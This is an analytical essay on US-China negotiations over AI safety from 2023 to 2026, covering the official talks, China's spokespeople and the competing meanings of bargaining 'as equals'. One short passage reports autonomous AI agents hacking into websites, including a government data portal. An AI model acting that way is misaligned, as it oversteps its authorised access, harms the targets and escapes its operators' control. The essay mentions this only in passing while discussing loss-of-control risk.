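# China and AI safety negotiations: what bargaining as equals would require

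## The talks so far and who speaks for China

China and the United States have talked about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) on and off since 2023, first at an international summit and then directly between the two governments. The talks concern the most capable AI systems, nearly all of which come from companies in these two countries, and the harm they could do in the wrong hands, out of their makers' control, or in a military chain of command. Chinese officials say they want these talks and that the two countries must hold them as equals. In 2026 the two presidents adopted "respect, fairness and reciprocity" as a formula for the whole relationship, according to News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026). American officials often remark that the United States is ahead, and Washington limits sales to China of the chips that AI runs on.

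### Terms and risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These programs write text and computer code, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves. Companies need specialised chips to train the models on vast amounts of data, and more chips to serve them to users. This computing power, known as "compute", is spread very unevenly. The research institute Epoch AI, whose figures appear in Hoje Macau's *IA* (2026), estimates that about 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added worldwide between 2022 and June 2026 went into the United States, and 10 per cent into China.

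Export controls account for some of that gap. The US government began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, citing national security, and later barred Chinese companies from buying them through overseas affiliates. Its newest rules, from late 2026, aim to stop Chinese companies from remotely renting high-end chips in third-country data centres, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Some sales still go ahead under licence, including those of Nvidia's H200 processor.

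Both governments worry that "non-state actors", the diplomatic term for terrorists, criminals and independent hackers, will misuse AI. This worry grew in spring 2026, when the American company Anthropic built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software and, by some reports, at turning them into working attacks. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of vetted users. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the model may have put AI safety back on the official agenda.

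Loss of control, a different danger, occurs when an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot stop or correct it in time. In 2026 the American company OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, the hack would have been a diplomatic incident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that in such a case neither the American nor the Chinese government has a clear way to assure the other that it is not under deliberate attack.

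The military worry is that commanders short of time will act on machine recommendations that nobody has checked. This worry is greatest in nuclear command, the systems through which leaders are warned of an attack and order a launch.

### From Bletchley to the two-year gap

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, attended, and China signed the closing declaration along with the United States, about two dozen other countries and the European Union. Wu told the meeting that all countries, whatever their size, have equal rights to develop and use AI. Later that month Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco and agreed to open talks on AI between their governments.

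The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, behind closed doors, and each government published its own summary the next day. As Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, the US National Security Council called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the American side had raised concerns over misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese foreign ministry called the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive, and stated its "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure", which chiefly meant the chip controls. Both sides acknowledged that AI carries risks, but they issued no joint statement and started no joint project.

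The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included officials who work on AI safety and critical technologies. The foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led for China, supported by the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Some Americans complained privately afterwards that they had faced diplomats and general policy officials who did not seriously engage with the risks of frontier models. Those Americans are unnamed, and the list of agencies shows that China did send its technical ministries. China's choice of lead agency is more revealing, because a department whose business is relations with America treated AI as one pillar of that relationship, much as China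 had earlier treated climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialist channel on risk.

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House announcement that Geopolitechs quotes. It was the first time the two countries' presidents had said so, and it remains the countries' most specific written statement about AI. The same month, the United States gathered AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, in San Francisco but did not invite China.

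No second round followed the Geneva talks for more than two years. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration showed little interest in a safety dialogue, and its AI negotiations with China were mostly about chips. Experts kept meeting unofficially, in what diplomats call Track 2 talks. Track 1 talks are official ones between governments.

### The talks of 2026

On 7 May 2026, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry who would lead for China if Trump's summit in Beijing opened AI talks, and the ministry replied that it had no information. Trump visited from 13 to 15 May, and on 19 May the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Trump told Fox News that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and that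 he wanted some guardrails, but that they were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after four months. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* noted that the Chinese side had not confirmed his forecast.

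Meanwhile, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, representatives of 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had promoted. Xi told the conference that AI should be a "symphony" of international cooperation, not a solo performance by any one country.

The second round of official talks took place in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. He Lifeng, a vice-premier and China's lead on trade, met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, according to Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026). Four days later, the Chinese commerce ministry said that He Lifeng and Bessent had held the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism, as CCTV News reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The agenda also covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. The English version in Global Times' *China, US hold first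 dialogue on AI* (2026) uses "first" only for the trade mechanism, so the claim is consistent with the earlier talks in Geneva.

Both sides had changed who led the talks since 2024. In China, a vice-premier had replaced a foreign ministry department, and in the US, the Treasury had replaced the National Security Council and the State Department. The higher rank gave the subject more weight. It also made the same few people responsible for AI risk, tariffs and chips, which makes it easier for either side to trade concessions on one for concessions on another.

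Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two. Both announce, in nearly the same words, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council, its cabinet, calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far beyond human ability in almost every field, but Trump uses it as a substitute for "AI", a term he dislikes, so the American text also covers today's models. The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to adopt his wording. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin on the same results from China's state news agency, Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence"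 throughout. The two governments' lists also differ on the date of the next meeting, which is "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese.

Three days later a foreign reporter asked Guo whether China, which had long favoured broad multilateral governance, had accepted the narrower American approach of warnings between two parties. Guo answered that the United Nations should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking with Washington through the intergovernmental dialogue, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). The longer text in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) presents the dialogue as part of building a relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity.

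Bessent described the American side's expectations in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. He said the two countries were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, and that he expected them to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The closest thing to a Chinese agenda came from an unnamed person on the negotiating side, who spoke to Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists a shared definition and grading of major risks, then rules on which incidents each side must report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if it does not. The third item is a wider framework in which China takes full part and other countries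 have a voice. Neither list identifies who would check each side's reports.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him. If it holds, this goes well beyond the Lima agreement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But the military rule rests on Bessent's interview. No written statement from the meeting contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Both governments support the general principle of human control, and Xinhua reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human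 control. However, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observes. American officials have not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

### The November round

It is unclear whether the round of talks due in November took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news group UDN, placed the preparations under the trade mechanism and gave the date as 27 November, but cited no official text for that date. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met in Shenzhen, the caption to Caixin's opinion column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month, which suggests that the Chinese press did not count the presidents' conversation as the promised session. Washington might count it, since the US text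 gave the timing as "by November" and Bessent had said in September that senior officials would discuss AI again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

No readout from either government or news report of a session on 27 November had surfaced by 4 December. The New York round had reached the Chinese press within a day and a ministry briefing within four, so after a week without news a postponement seems more likely than a meeting, though officials may have met quietly. Relations had meanwhile worsened over computing power. On 1 December the commerce ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress China's AI development through its rules on remote access, as Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reported, and on 4 December Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain". Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth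 time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

### Who speaks for China

Xi's own words carry the most authority, and officials below him present their statements as carrying them out. The commerce ministry described the New York round as "guided by the important consensus between the two heads of state", and the foreign ministry ties the AI dialogue to the presidents' formula. The few people with a mandate to negotiate or set policy come next. He Lifeng conducts the AI talks. Wang Yi is foreign minister, but he also sits on the Communist Party's Politburo and heads the office of its foreign affairs commission, which ranks above the ministry. When he called on 13 November for more dialogue with the United States on AI, he was speaking in his Party capacity, according to VOV's *Trung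 Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). He was addressing the American delegation to a dialogue between the two countries' political parties, hosted by the Party's International Department. Officials, business people and scholars attend it together, so it falls somewhere between Track 1 and Track 2.

The foreign ministry's spokespeople give the official position, usually in set phrases. Asked on 16 November about an American supply-chain pact with nine countries, Mao Ning said AI should have no closed "small circles" (曾 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). The spokespeople's silence is weak evidence that there are no talks, since the ministry said it had "no information" on AI talks twelve days before it confirmed them. The commerce ministry speaks on export controls and, since September, on the AI dialogue. Its account of the New York round does not mention the technical agencies that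 went to Geneva.

Party and state media differ in authority. Xinhua publishes official texts. The *People's Daily* is the Party's own newspaper, and just before the May summit it named AI safety and climate change as challenges the two countries share. The *Global Times*, a tabloid from the same publisher, is more combative and less authoritative. Yuyuan Tantian can publish a negotiator's views without committing the government to them.

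The institutes include the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, which foreign analysts generally link to the Ministry of State Security, and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), which answers to the State Council. The university centers that write most about talks with America are the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua in Beijing and the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan in Shanghai. Retired officials and a few scientists and policy scholars move in the same circles. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. The US senator Bernie Sanders invited Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xue Lan of Tsinghua to a discussion of AI safety.

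Companies say less about diplomacy, although any agreement would bind them first. Alibaba and Tencent have told investors that Chinese labs will increasingly depend on domestic chips, but this doesn't imply a view on what agreement Beijing should sign.

Scholars' articles are evidence of the debate inside China, but they cannot by themselves show what the government will accept, because the scholars have no mandate and disagree with one another. Around the May summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS called a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommended narrow technical exchanges, while her colleague Sun Chenghao proposed an agenda that ran from nuclear command to employment and climate change. An essay from CICIR argued that only China and the United States could drive the world towards effective governance. Cai Cuihong of Fudan warned against a closed club of a few technological powers. None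 of the four described quite the arrangement that Guo gave as the official line in September, with the United Nations at the centre and the bilateral talks beside it.

These writers are not independent in the American sense either, because they work for state bodies or state universities and publish under censorship. Officials at least tolerate an argument that keeps appearing, and may sometimes want to test it, but it is hard for outsiders to tell which. In January 2026 Zhao Hai of CASS called at Davos for the revival of official AI talks, and in May the government agreed to them. He may have been preparing audiences for that decision, or he may have reached the same conclusion before the government did. A demand becomes evidence of policy when a minister repeats it or a readout includes it, as happened with the protest over chips at Geneva.

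## Five meanings of "equals"

Chinese ministers repeat the demand for equality, and few American officials would reject it outright. But "equals" can mean at least five things, and a government can accept one and refuse another without contradicting itself. Two delegations can therefore agree to meet as equals and still disagree about who drafts the text and who inspects whom.

### The definitions

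Sovereign equality means that every state, whatever its size, takes on treaty duties only by its own consent, and that no state has legal authority over another. The United Nations Charter makes this principle the basis of the organisation. China already has this legal status, so it does not need to win it in talks on AI.

Two sides have equal standing in a particular negotiation when they have the same say over whether and where they meet, what they discuss, and the text. The two governments gave their new dialogue different names, which was a small dispute over standing, since neither simply adopted the other's wording.

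Reciprocity means that both sides promise to take on the same kind of duties, and that neither inspects the other without being inspected itself. A channel on which both governments must report serious incidents is reciprocal, but it would not be reciprocal for American testers to examine Chinese models if no Chinese testers examined American ones.

Parity is rough equality in a measured capability, such as the performance of the best models, the amount of compute or the number of warheads. Two countries can be level on one measure and far apart on another, so a claim of parity means little without a stated measure. Negotiators can't create parity by treating each other courteously, but a deal on chips could move two countries towards or away from it.

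Equal security means that an agreement leaves neither side more exposed to the other than it was before. Rivals can have equal security with very different arsenals. Equal numbers don't guarantee it, because if two countries cut their missiles to the same total, the one whose missiles are easier to destroy on the ground may end up less safe.

### The Chinese words

The usual Chinese word for equality is 平等 (*píngděng*). In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told a UN meeting that AI governance should uphold sovereign equality, with "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). The Chinese text uses 平等 each time. In one sentence, Ma covered legal status, a say in decisions and a share of the gains, the last of which falls outside all five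 meanings. Mao Ning used the word more loosely in June 2026, when she called for an "open, equal, fair and non-discriminatory environment" for AI development (Zhao, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*, 2026). Neither official asked for equal capability.

对等 (*duìděng*) is closer to "matching". Chinese protocol officers use it when a host of the same rank receives a guest, and Chinese newspapers translate Trump's "reciprocal tariffs" as 对等关税. In a negotiation it mostly means reciprocity, and it also implies some equality of standing where rank is at stake. But Chinese writers also use it to say whether two rivals are equal in strength, and there it means parity. Someone reading a translation can easily mistake a demand for matching obligations for a demand for matching power.

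The presidents' formula of respect, fairness and reciprocity raises a similar problem. "Reciprocity" can translate either 对等 or 互惠 (*hùhuì*), "mutual benefit". Both sides can benefit from an agreement under which only one submits to inspection.

相互尊重 (*xiānghù zūnzhòng*), "mutual respect", is closest to equal standing, backed by sovereign equality. Chinese diplomats also use it to mean that neither side should interfere in the other's political system or question its territory. This is hard to reconcile with an equal say over the agenda, because the Americans may want to raise those subjects.

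The nearest official Chinese phrase to equal security is 共同安全, "common security". China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which the government resubmitted to a UN commission as *Contribution by China* (2025), opens with a call for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security. It provides no way to tell whether an agreement meets that standard. A later clause, in the Chinese text on the Shanghai planning commission's website, opposes using a technological advantage in AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs. China evidently assumed that some states would be ahead and wanted sovereign equality to hold anyway.

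### "From a position of strength"

Many American officials start from a different idea. They hold that a country should bargain while it is ahead, from a position of strength, because its lead brings the other side to the table or improves the terms. The Biden administration described its first high-level meeting with Chinese officials in this way. The White House said beforehand that it was meeting from a "position of strength" and "in lockstep" with allies, according to DW's *Is the US trying to turn China into a pariah?*

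The meeting opened in Anchorage, Alaska, on 18 March 2021. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, began with American concerns over Xinjiang, Hong Kong, Taiwan, cyberattacks and the coercion of allies, and said these were not merely internal matters. Yang Jiechi, then the Communist Party's most senior diplomat, replied at length. Wang Yi protested that Washington had escalated its sanctions over Hong Kong the day before, and said this was no way to welcome guests.

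After Blinken and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had answered, Yang spoke again. According to the US State Department's *Full transcript of the US China talks* (2021), he asked whether the United States meant to speak to China "in a condescending way from a position of strength". He said it "does not have the qualification" to do that, and didn't have it 20 or 30 years earlier either. (The transcript swaps Yang's and Wang's names here.) Neither American had used the phrase "position of strength" in his opening remarks, so Yang was answering the White House's briefing as much as the people in front of him.

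The Chinese wording is 从实力的地位出发, literally "setting out from a position of strength". According to a Chinese summary on the English-learning site 21英语网 (2021), the United States isn't qualified to talk down to China (居高临下, "looking down from a height"), and dealings with China must be based on mutual respect (相互尊重).

Yang's reference to 20 or 30 years earlier shows that he did not mean China had earned equal treatment by catching up, since in the 1990s it was far poorer and militarily far weaker than the United States. He was claiming equal standing while conceding that parity did not exist. In the same session, he said that China's income per head was only a fifth of America's and called the United States the "champion" in the ability to launch cyberattacks.

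Others thought China's new power explained Yang Jiechi's tone. The subtitle of Nikkei Asia's *Alaska tirade shows China and the US are further apart than ever* calls the pushback a sign of Beijing's growing confidence. Xinmin Weekly (2021), a Shanghai magazine, quoted the scholar Yang Cheng, who said that a strong state has more room in diplomacy because it has more levers. He thought such a state might also speak and act more forcefully, and his main example was the United States under George W. Bush. This explanation is compatible with what Yang Jiechi said, because a country may think it was always entitled to equal standing but insist on it publicly only once it is strong enough to bear the consequences.

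Bessent applied the idea of strength to AI during the Beijing summit. On 14 May 2026 he told CNBC that the US and China could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead", as Avcioglu (2026) reported in *US can hold AI talks with China*. He doubted the two countries would be having the same discussions if China "were this far ahead of us". Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that he also attributed Beijing's interest in guardrails to the American lead.

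These remarks contain two claims. One is that the lead makes China want to talk, perhaps because it worries about models it cannot match. The other is that the lead makes the United States willing to talk, perhaps because it expects to give up little. Neither can be the whole explanation, because the United States was also ahead during the two years after Geneva, when the governments held no official AI talks. The arrival of Mythos better explains the timing. Nobody can check whether the talks would happen with China in front, because China has never been ahead.

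Three research assistants at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance summarise Bessent's remarks as "Leadership Enables Dialogue" in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). They think he wanted to show that Washington was raising AI from a position of strength, so that nobody would take the offer of talks for weakness. They also argue that by calling the two countries "the two AI superpowers", the American side acknowledged for the first time that China was a peer competitor able to stand on an "equal footing" with it.

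If "equal footing" means parity, the second reading goes further than the words support. Bessent said in the same period that China was substantially behind, and on 29 May he called it "second" and "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. He did treat China as the one country worth negotiating with, which is a concession about its standing. The Fudan researchers doubt that the American lead is large, citing a 2.7 per cent gap between the top American and Chinese models on one public ranking. Their more serious objection is to how Bessent planned to use the lead. He told CNBC that Washington would "put in U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and roll them out to the world, which they took as a bid to write the global rules.

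Bessent's language had softened by November. He spoke of exchanging best practices with China and, in the same speech, said he wanted a relationship "on the basis of balance and reciprocity", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he had not given up on America's lead. In June he had called China getting ahead America's biggest risk on AI, according to Seth (2026) in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. The United States therefore offers China reciprocity and some measure of equal standing while aiming to prevent parity, a position that is consistent but uncomfortable for Beijing.

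Some Americans doubt that this combination can last. Anthropic wants tighter export controls to protect the American lead, arguing that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, replied that publicly describing Chinese progress as dependent on loopholes and "illicit extraction" will make technical safety talks harder, according to the news site Domino Theory. His complaint is partly about respect, since it concerns how Washington talks about China while asking for its cooperation.

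No single speech or document seems to have introduced the phrase "position of equals" into AI debates. The closest wording comes from Chinese commentary on the Anchorage meeting. The day after it opened, a Chinese news site ran Huanqiu's *China-US Dialogue Must Start by Clarifying the Principle of Equality* (2021). Five days later, Yi's *A position of strength or the principle of equality* (2021) contrasted the two ideas and urged the countries to cooperate "as equals". Neither piece was about AI. Later writers on AI used similar phrases, such as Fudan's "equal footing". TV Azteca's *La conversación sobre seguridad de la IA entre China y Estados Unidos*, a Spanish-language commentary that argues China's case, calls it a good sign that the two sides sit down "en condiciones de igualdad" (on equal terms) at all. The English phrase looks like a retort to "position of strength" that several people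 could have coined independently.

### Cases where the meanings come apart

The two governments could accept identical duties that in practice restrict only one of them. Suppose both promise not to release any model above a certain level of hacking ability until outside experts have tested it. If only American companies can build such a model, the promise does not yet affect Chinese companies. In the same situation, a ban on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, would mainly restrict Chinese companies, because the companies in front have little to gain from copying those behind. Both rules are reciprocal on paper, but whether they give equal security depends on who is ahead and by how much.

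American sceptics also worry that any agreement, even one with identical rules, would constrain the United States more than China. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, accepts that China's record on a 2015 cybersecurity agreement is a reason for vigilance. Because this worry is about compliance, it would remain even if the two countries' models were equally good. Other Americans do not seek equal duties. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, has proposed agreements that would put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities, as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

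Countries with very unequal arsenals can have equal votes on the UN Security Council. China has had the same veto as the United States since the People's Republic took over the Chinese seat in 1971, although its nuclear arsenal was then a tiny fraction of the American one and is still much smaller. Sovereign equality does not guarantee equal standing on the Council, since India and Germany are as sovereign as China but have no veto.

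A weaker state can also be an equal by writing half the text. Yuyuan Tantian's list for the November round began with a shared definition and grading of major AI risks. If Chinese officials drafted that scale and American officials drafted the rules for reporting, China would have equal standing regardless of the gap between the two countries' models. But China might still end up less secure, because a detailed report of how a model broke into a network is most useful to the country whose engineers can best exploit the information, which in 2026 is probably the United States.

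In the reverse case, a state is strong but the other side treats it as a pupil. On the day of Bessent's CNBC interview, Cai Cuihong of Fudan published an essay calling for reciprocity in reporting incidents, evaluating models and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults). She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Matching America's best models would give China parity, but not equal standing if Washington still arrived with finished tests for China to adopt.

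### Must China catch up first?

Anyone who hears "equals" as parity can build a simple argument that talks on AI safety are premature:

1. China will bargain over AI only as an equal.
2. Two states can bargain as equals only when their capabilities are roughly equal.
3. China's AI capability is well below America's.
4. So China will not bargain until it has caught up.

The conclusion follows only if "equal" means the same thing in the first two steps, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both true. If "equal" means equal standing, step 1 is credible, because that is what Yang and Cai asked for, but step 2 is false. China held official AI talks in 2024 and 2026, and both times its officials presented the talks as a meeting between equals while the United States was ahead. If "equal" means parity, step 2 is true by definition, but step 1 becomes a prediction that China will refuse to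 negotiate while it is behind, which the same talks show to be false.

One way to repair the argument is to read step 2 as a causal claim that the stronger side will not in practice give a weaker one an equal say. Huang Ping, an associate professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, offers some support for this. In a 2025 essay, translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, he writes that the United States seeks indisputable dominance in AI and may compel other countries to follow its rules by controlling chips, models and the interfaces through which other software uses them. A government that depends on a rival's technology may be afraid to use its vote, even if that vote is equal.

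Huang's answer is approximate parity. He wants China to keep pace in the most urgent areas and not try to "crush" its opponent. He accepts that China lags in original breakthroughs, which he calls going "from 0 to 1", and thinks it is better at turning inventions into widely used products, "from 1 to 10". He therefore advises against spending disproportionately on basic research, and wants state companies and government departments to create demand for AI by buying it. He also warns against complete self-sufficiency, because companies that depend on selling products need open markets.

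Huang's advice is about how to compete, and approximate parity is his goal for that competition, not a precondition for talks. His reasoning also supports less than full parity. To resist compulsion, a country needs enough capability of its own to survive being cut off, which may be well short of matching the best American model. Step 3 also depends on the measure of parity. On Huang's account, China could trail in the most advanced models and lead in the use of AI across the economy, and it is unclear which matters more in negotiations.

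The argument is stronger if step 1 refers to equal security and "bargain" means signing binding limits. A country that is behind has reason to refuse a freeze, which would make its disadvantage permanent. That reason doesn't apply to talking, or to signing rules that don't restrict how fast the country can catch up, such as a duty to report incidents. China has shown itself willing to talk and, in September, agreed in principle to rules of this kind.

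McGuire reaches a similar conclusion about binding limits without relying on equality. He argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that an effective agreement on AI safety is unattainable as long as China believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for breaking an agreement. The two arguments have opposite implications for American policy. If China is waiting for parity, a narrower gap should make it more willing to sign, whereas McGuire's argument implies that it should become more willing as the gap grows, once it gives up hope of catching up. The 2026 agreements cannot show which argument is right, because neither the dialogue nor the incident channel limits the models that either country may build.

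## The conditions Chinese commentators set

China entered talks without waiting for parity, so its conditions must be something else. Chinese officials and scholars have asked for respect, matching obligations, an end to American chip controls, safe places for scientists to meet and a larger role for the United Nations. They seldom say what China will do if these demands aren't met. A demand can be a precondition for talking, for signing or for complying. Lifting chip controls, for example, is a precondition for talking only if a government refuses to send a delegation until they are lifted.

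### What officials ask for

The foreign ministry attached no condition to the dialogue when confirming it in May. Guo Jiakun said that China and the United States, as "two leading AI powers", needed to work together on developing and governing AI (Gong 2026, *U.S., China agree to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI*). Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top" on safety and suggested that the two countries "check brakes before setting off" (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

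By September Guo was linking the dialogue to the presidents' formula, in words that Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) translates as "integral to the vision" of the new relationship. The formula there describes the whole relationship, and Guo did not say that China would leave the talks if Washington fell short of it. Xi linked AI safety to the formula even more loosely in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he applied the formula to cooperation on narcotics, illegal migration and online fraud, then asked for closer coordination on AI safety without repeating it.

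In a statement of 1 December, the commerce ministry gave the formula in Chinese as 尊重、公平、对等, which HK01's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白* (2026) reproduces in traditional characters. The third term, 对等, means "matching" rather than "mutual benefit" (互惠), so an agreement that bound only one side would not meet it. It is unclear whether Beijing cares more about matching duties or matching rank.

On 4 December, He Lifeng told Ian Bremmer, president of the American consultancy Eurasia Group, that China and the United States meant to continue settling their differences through dialogue on an equal footing, according to 24 Chasa's *Хъ Лифън се срещна с президента на „Евразия Груп“* (2026). He was speaking about trade, but he is also responsible for the AI talks. Since he spoke of continuing, he seemed to think the talks were already equal.

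### Chips and "containment"

The harshest demands concern American technology policy, which Chinese writers call "containment", a Cold War term for holding back a rival's power. In the same statement of 1 December, the commerce ministry urged Washington to stop imposing unilateral restrictions on China. Its complaints extended well beyond chips to the blacklisting of Chinese companies and over 20 measures taken by the American telecommunications regulator since Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025.

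The *People's Daily* made similar complaints in June, while calling AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States. Tian (2026), in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*, reports that the newspaper blamed "some people" in America for investment restrictions, chip controls and curbs on cloud computing. This wording avoided blaming Trump, who had agreed to the dialogue a month earlier. The newspaper did not say that cooperation had to wait until the curbs ended.

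Later that month People's Daily Online (2026) interviewed several scholars who connected the two subjects more closely. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law argued that the abuse of "security" for geopolitical ends had badly damaged mutual trust. She said growing confrontation in cyberspace had also made it harder for countries to cooperate on security standards and risk assessment. If she is right, containment makes the United States less safe as well.

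Two other commentators differed on whether trust or cooperation should come first. Li Yan, who directs an institute at CICIR, wanted the two countries to deepen AI cooperation on the basis of mutual trust. Chen Qi of Tsinghua University wanted them to build trust by exploring cooperation in non-sensitive areas. Taken strictly, Li's order would rule out most talks with the United States in 2026, and the two governments have followed Chen's instead.

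Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, went further in separating the subjects. He told the news agency AFP in May that leaving high-end chips to other meetings "may help create a better atmosphere", as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. In September, the governments instead put AI under the trade mechanism.

His colleague Xiao Qian has made the most modest request about restrictions. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published on 3 September 2026, she asks both sides to avoid additional sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue". Washington could meet this request by keeping every existing control and changing only the timing of new ones.

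### What scholars want from the talks

Xiao also wants officials and commentators to stop presenting every AI development as a move in a strategic contest. She asks for safe venues, online or in third countries, where scientists from both sides can disagree openly. Without naming a government, she writes that researchers should not have to worry that joining a technical discussion in good faith will make later travel harder or bring trouble to their institutions.

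Xiao does not make these suggestions a condition for attending. She writes that "meaningful progress" is likely to depend on a minimum of mutual confidence, and that they would make such progress easier. Four months earlier, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), she had asked Washington for "a shift in mindset", arguing that treating China only as a rival would leave less room for cooperation. By September she was finding contradictions in both governments' policies.

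Sun comes closer to stating a condition for signing. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), he calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and says both sides should weigh its possible benefits there. He proposes that they break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identify the risk at each step, and agree on red lines that both can accept. For now, he wants the two militaries to build on statements of principle and not rush into substantive talks, because neither side can be very open about its nuclear forces and trust is low. An agreement on his terms would therefore have to do without much inspection, at least at first.

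Cai Cuihong's demand for reciprocity and her rejection of frameworks defined by America alone belong at the same stage. She adds that "AI security" should not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of talent.

Several prominent figures have urged cooperation without attaching conditions. Zhao Hai did so at Davos, where he called for official talks to resume, and Fu Ying did so in Munich, in a speech on catastrophic risks. The CICIR essay of 13 May warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. It listed AI among the areas where the two countries should build "constructive strategic stability". The essay was evidently close to official thinking, since the presidents adopted that phrase for the overall relationship the same week.

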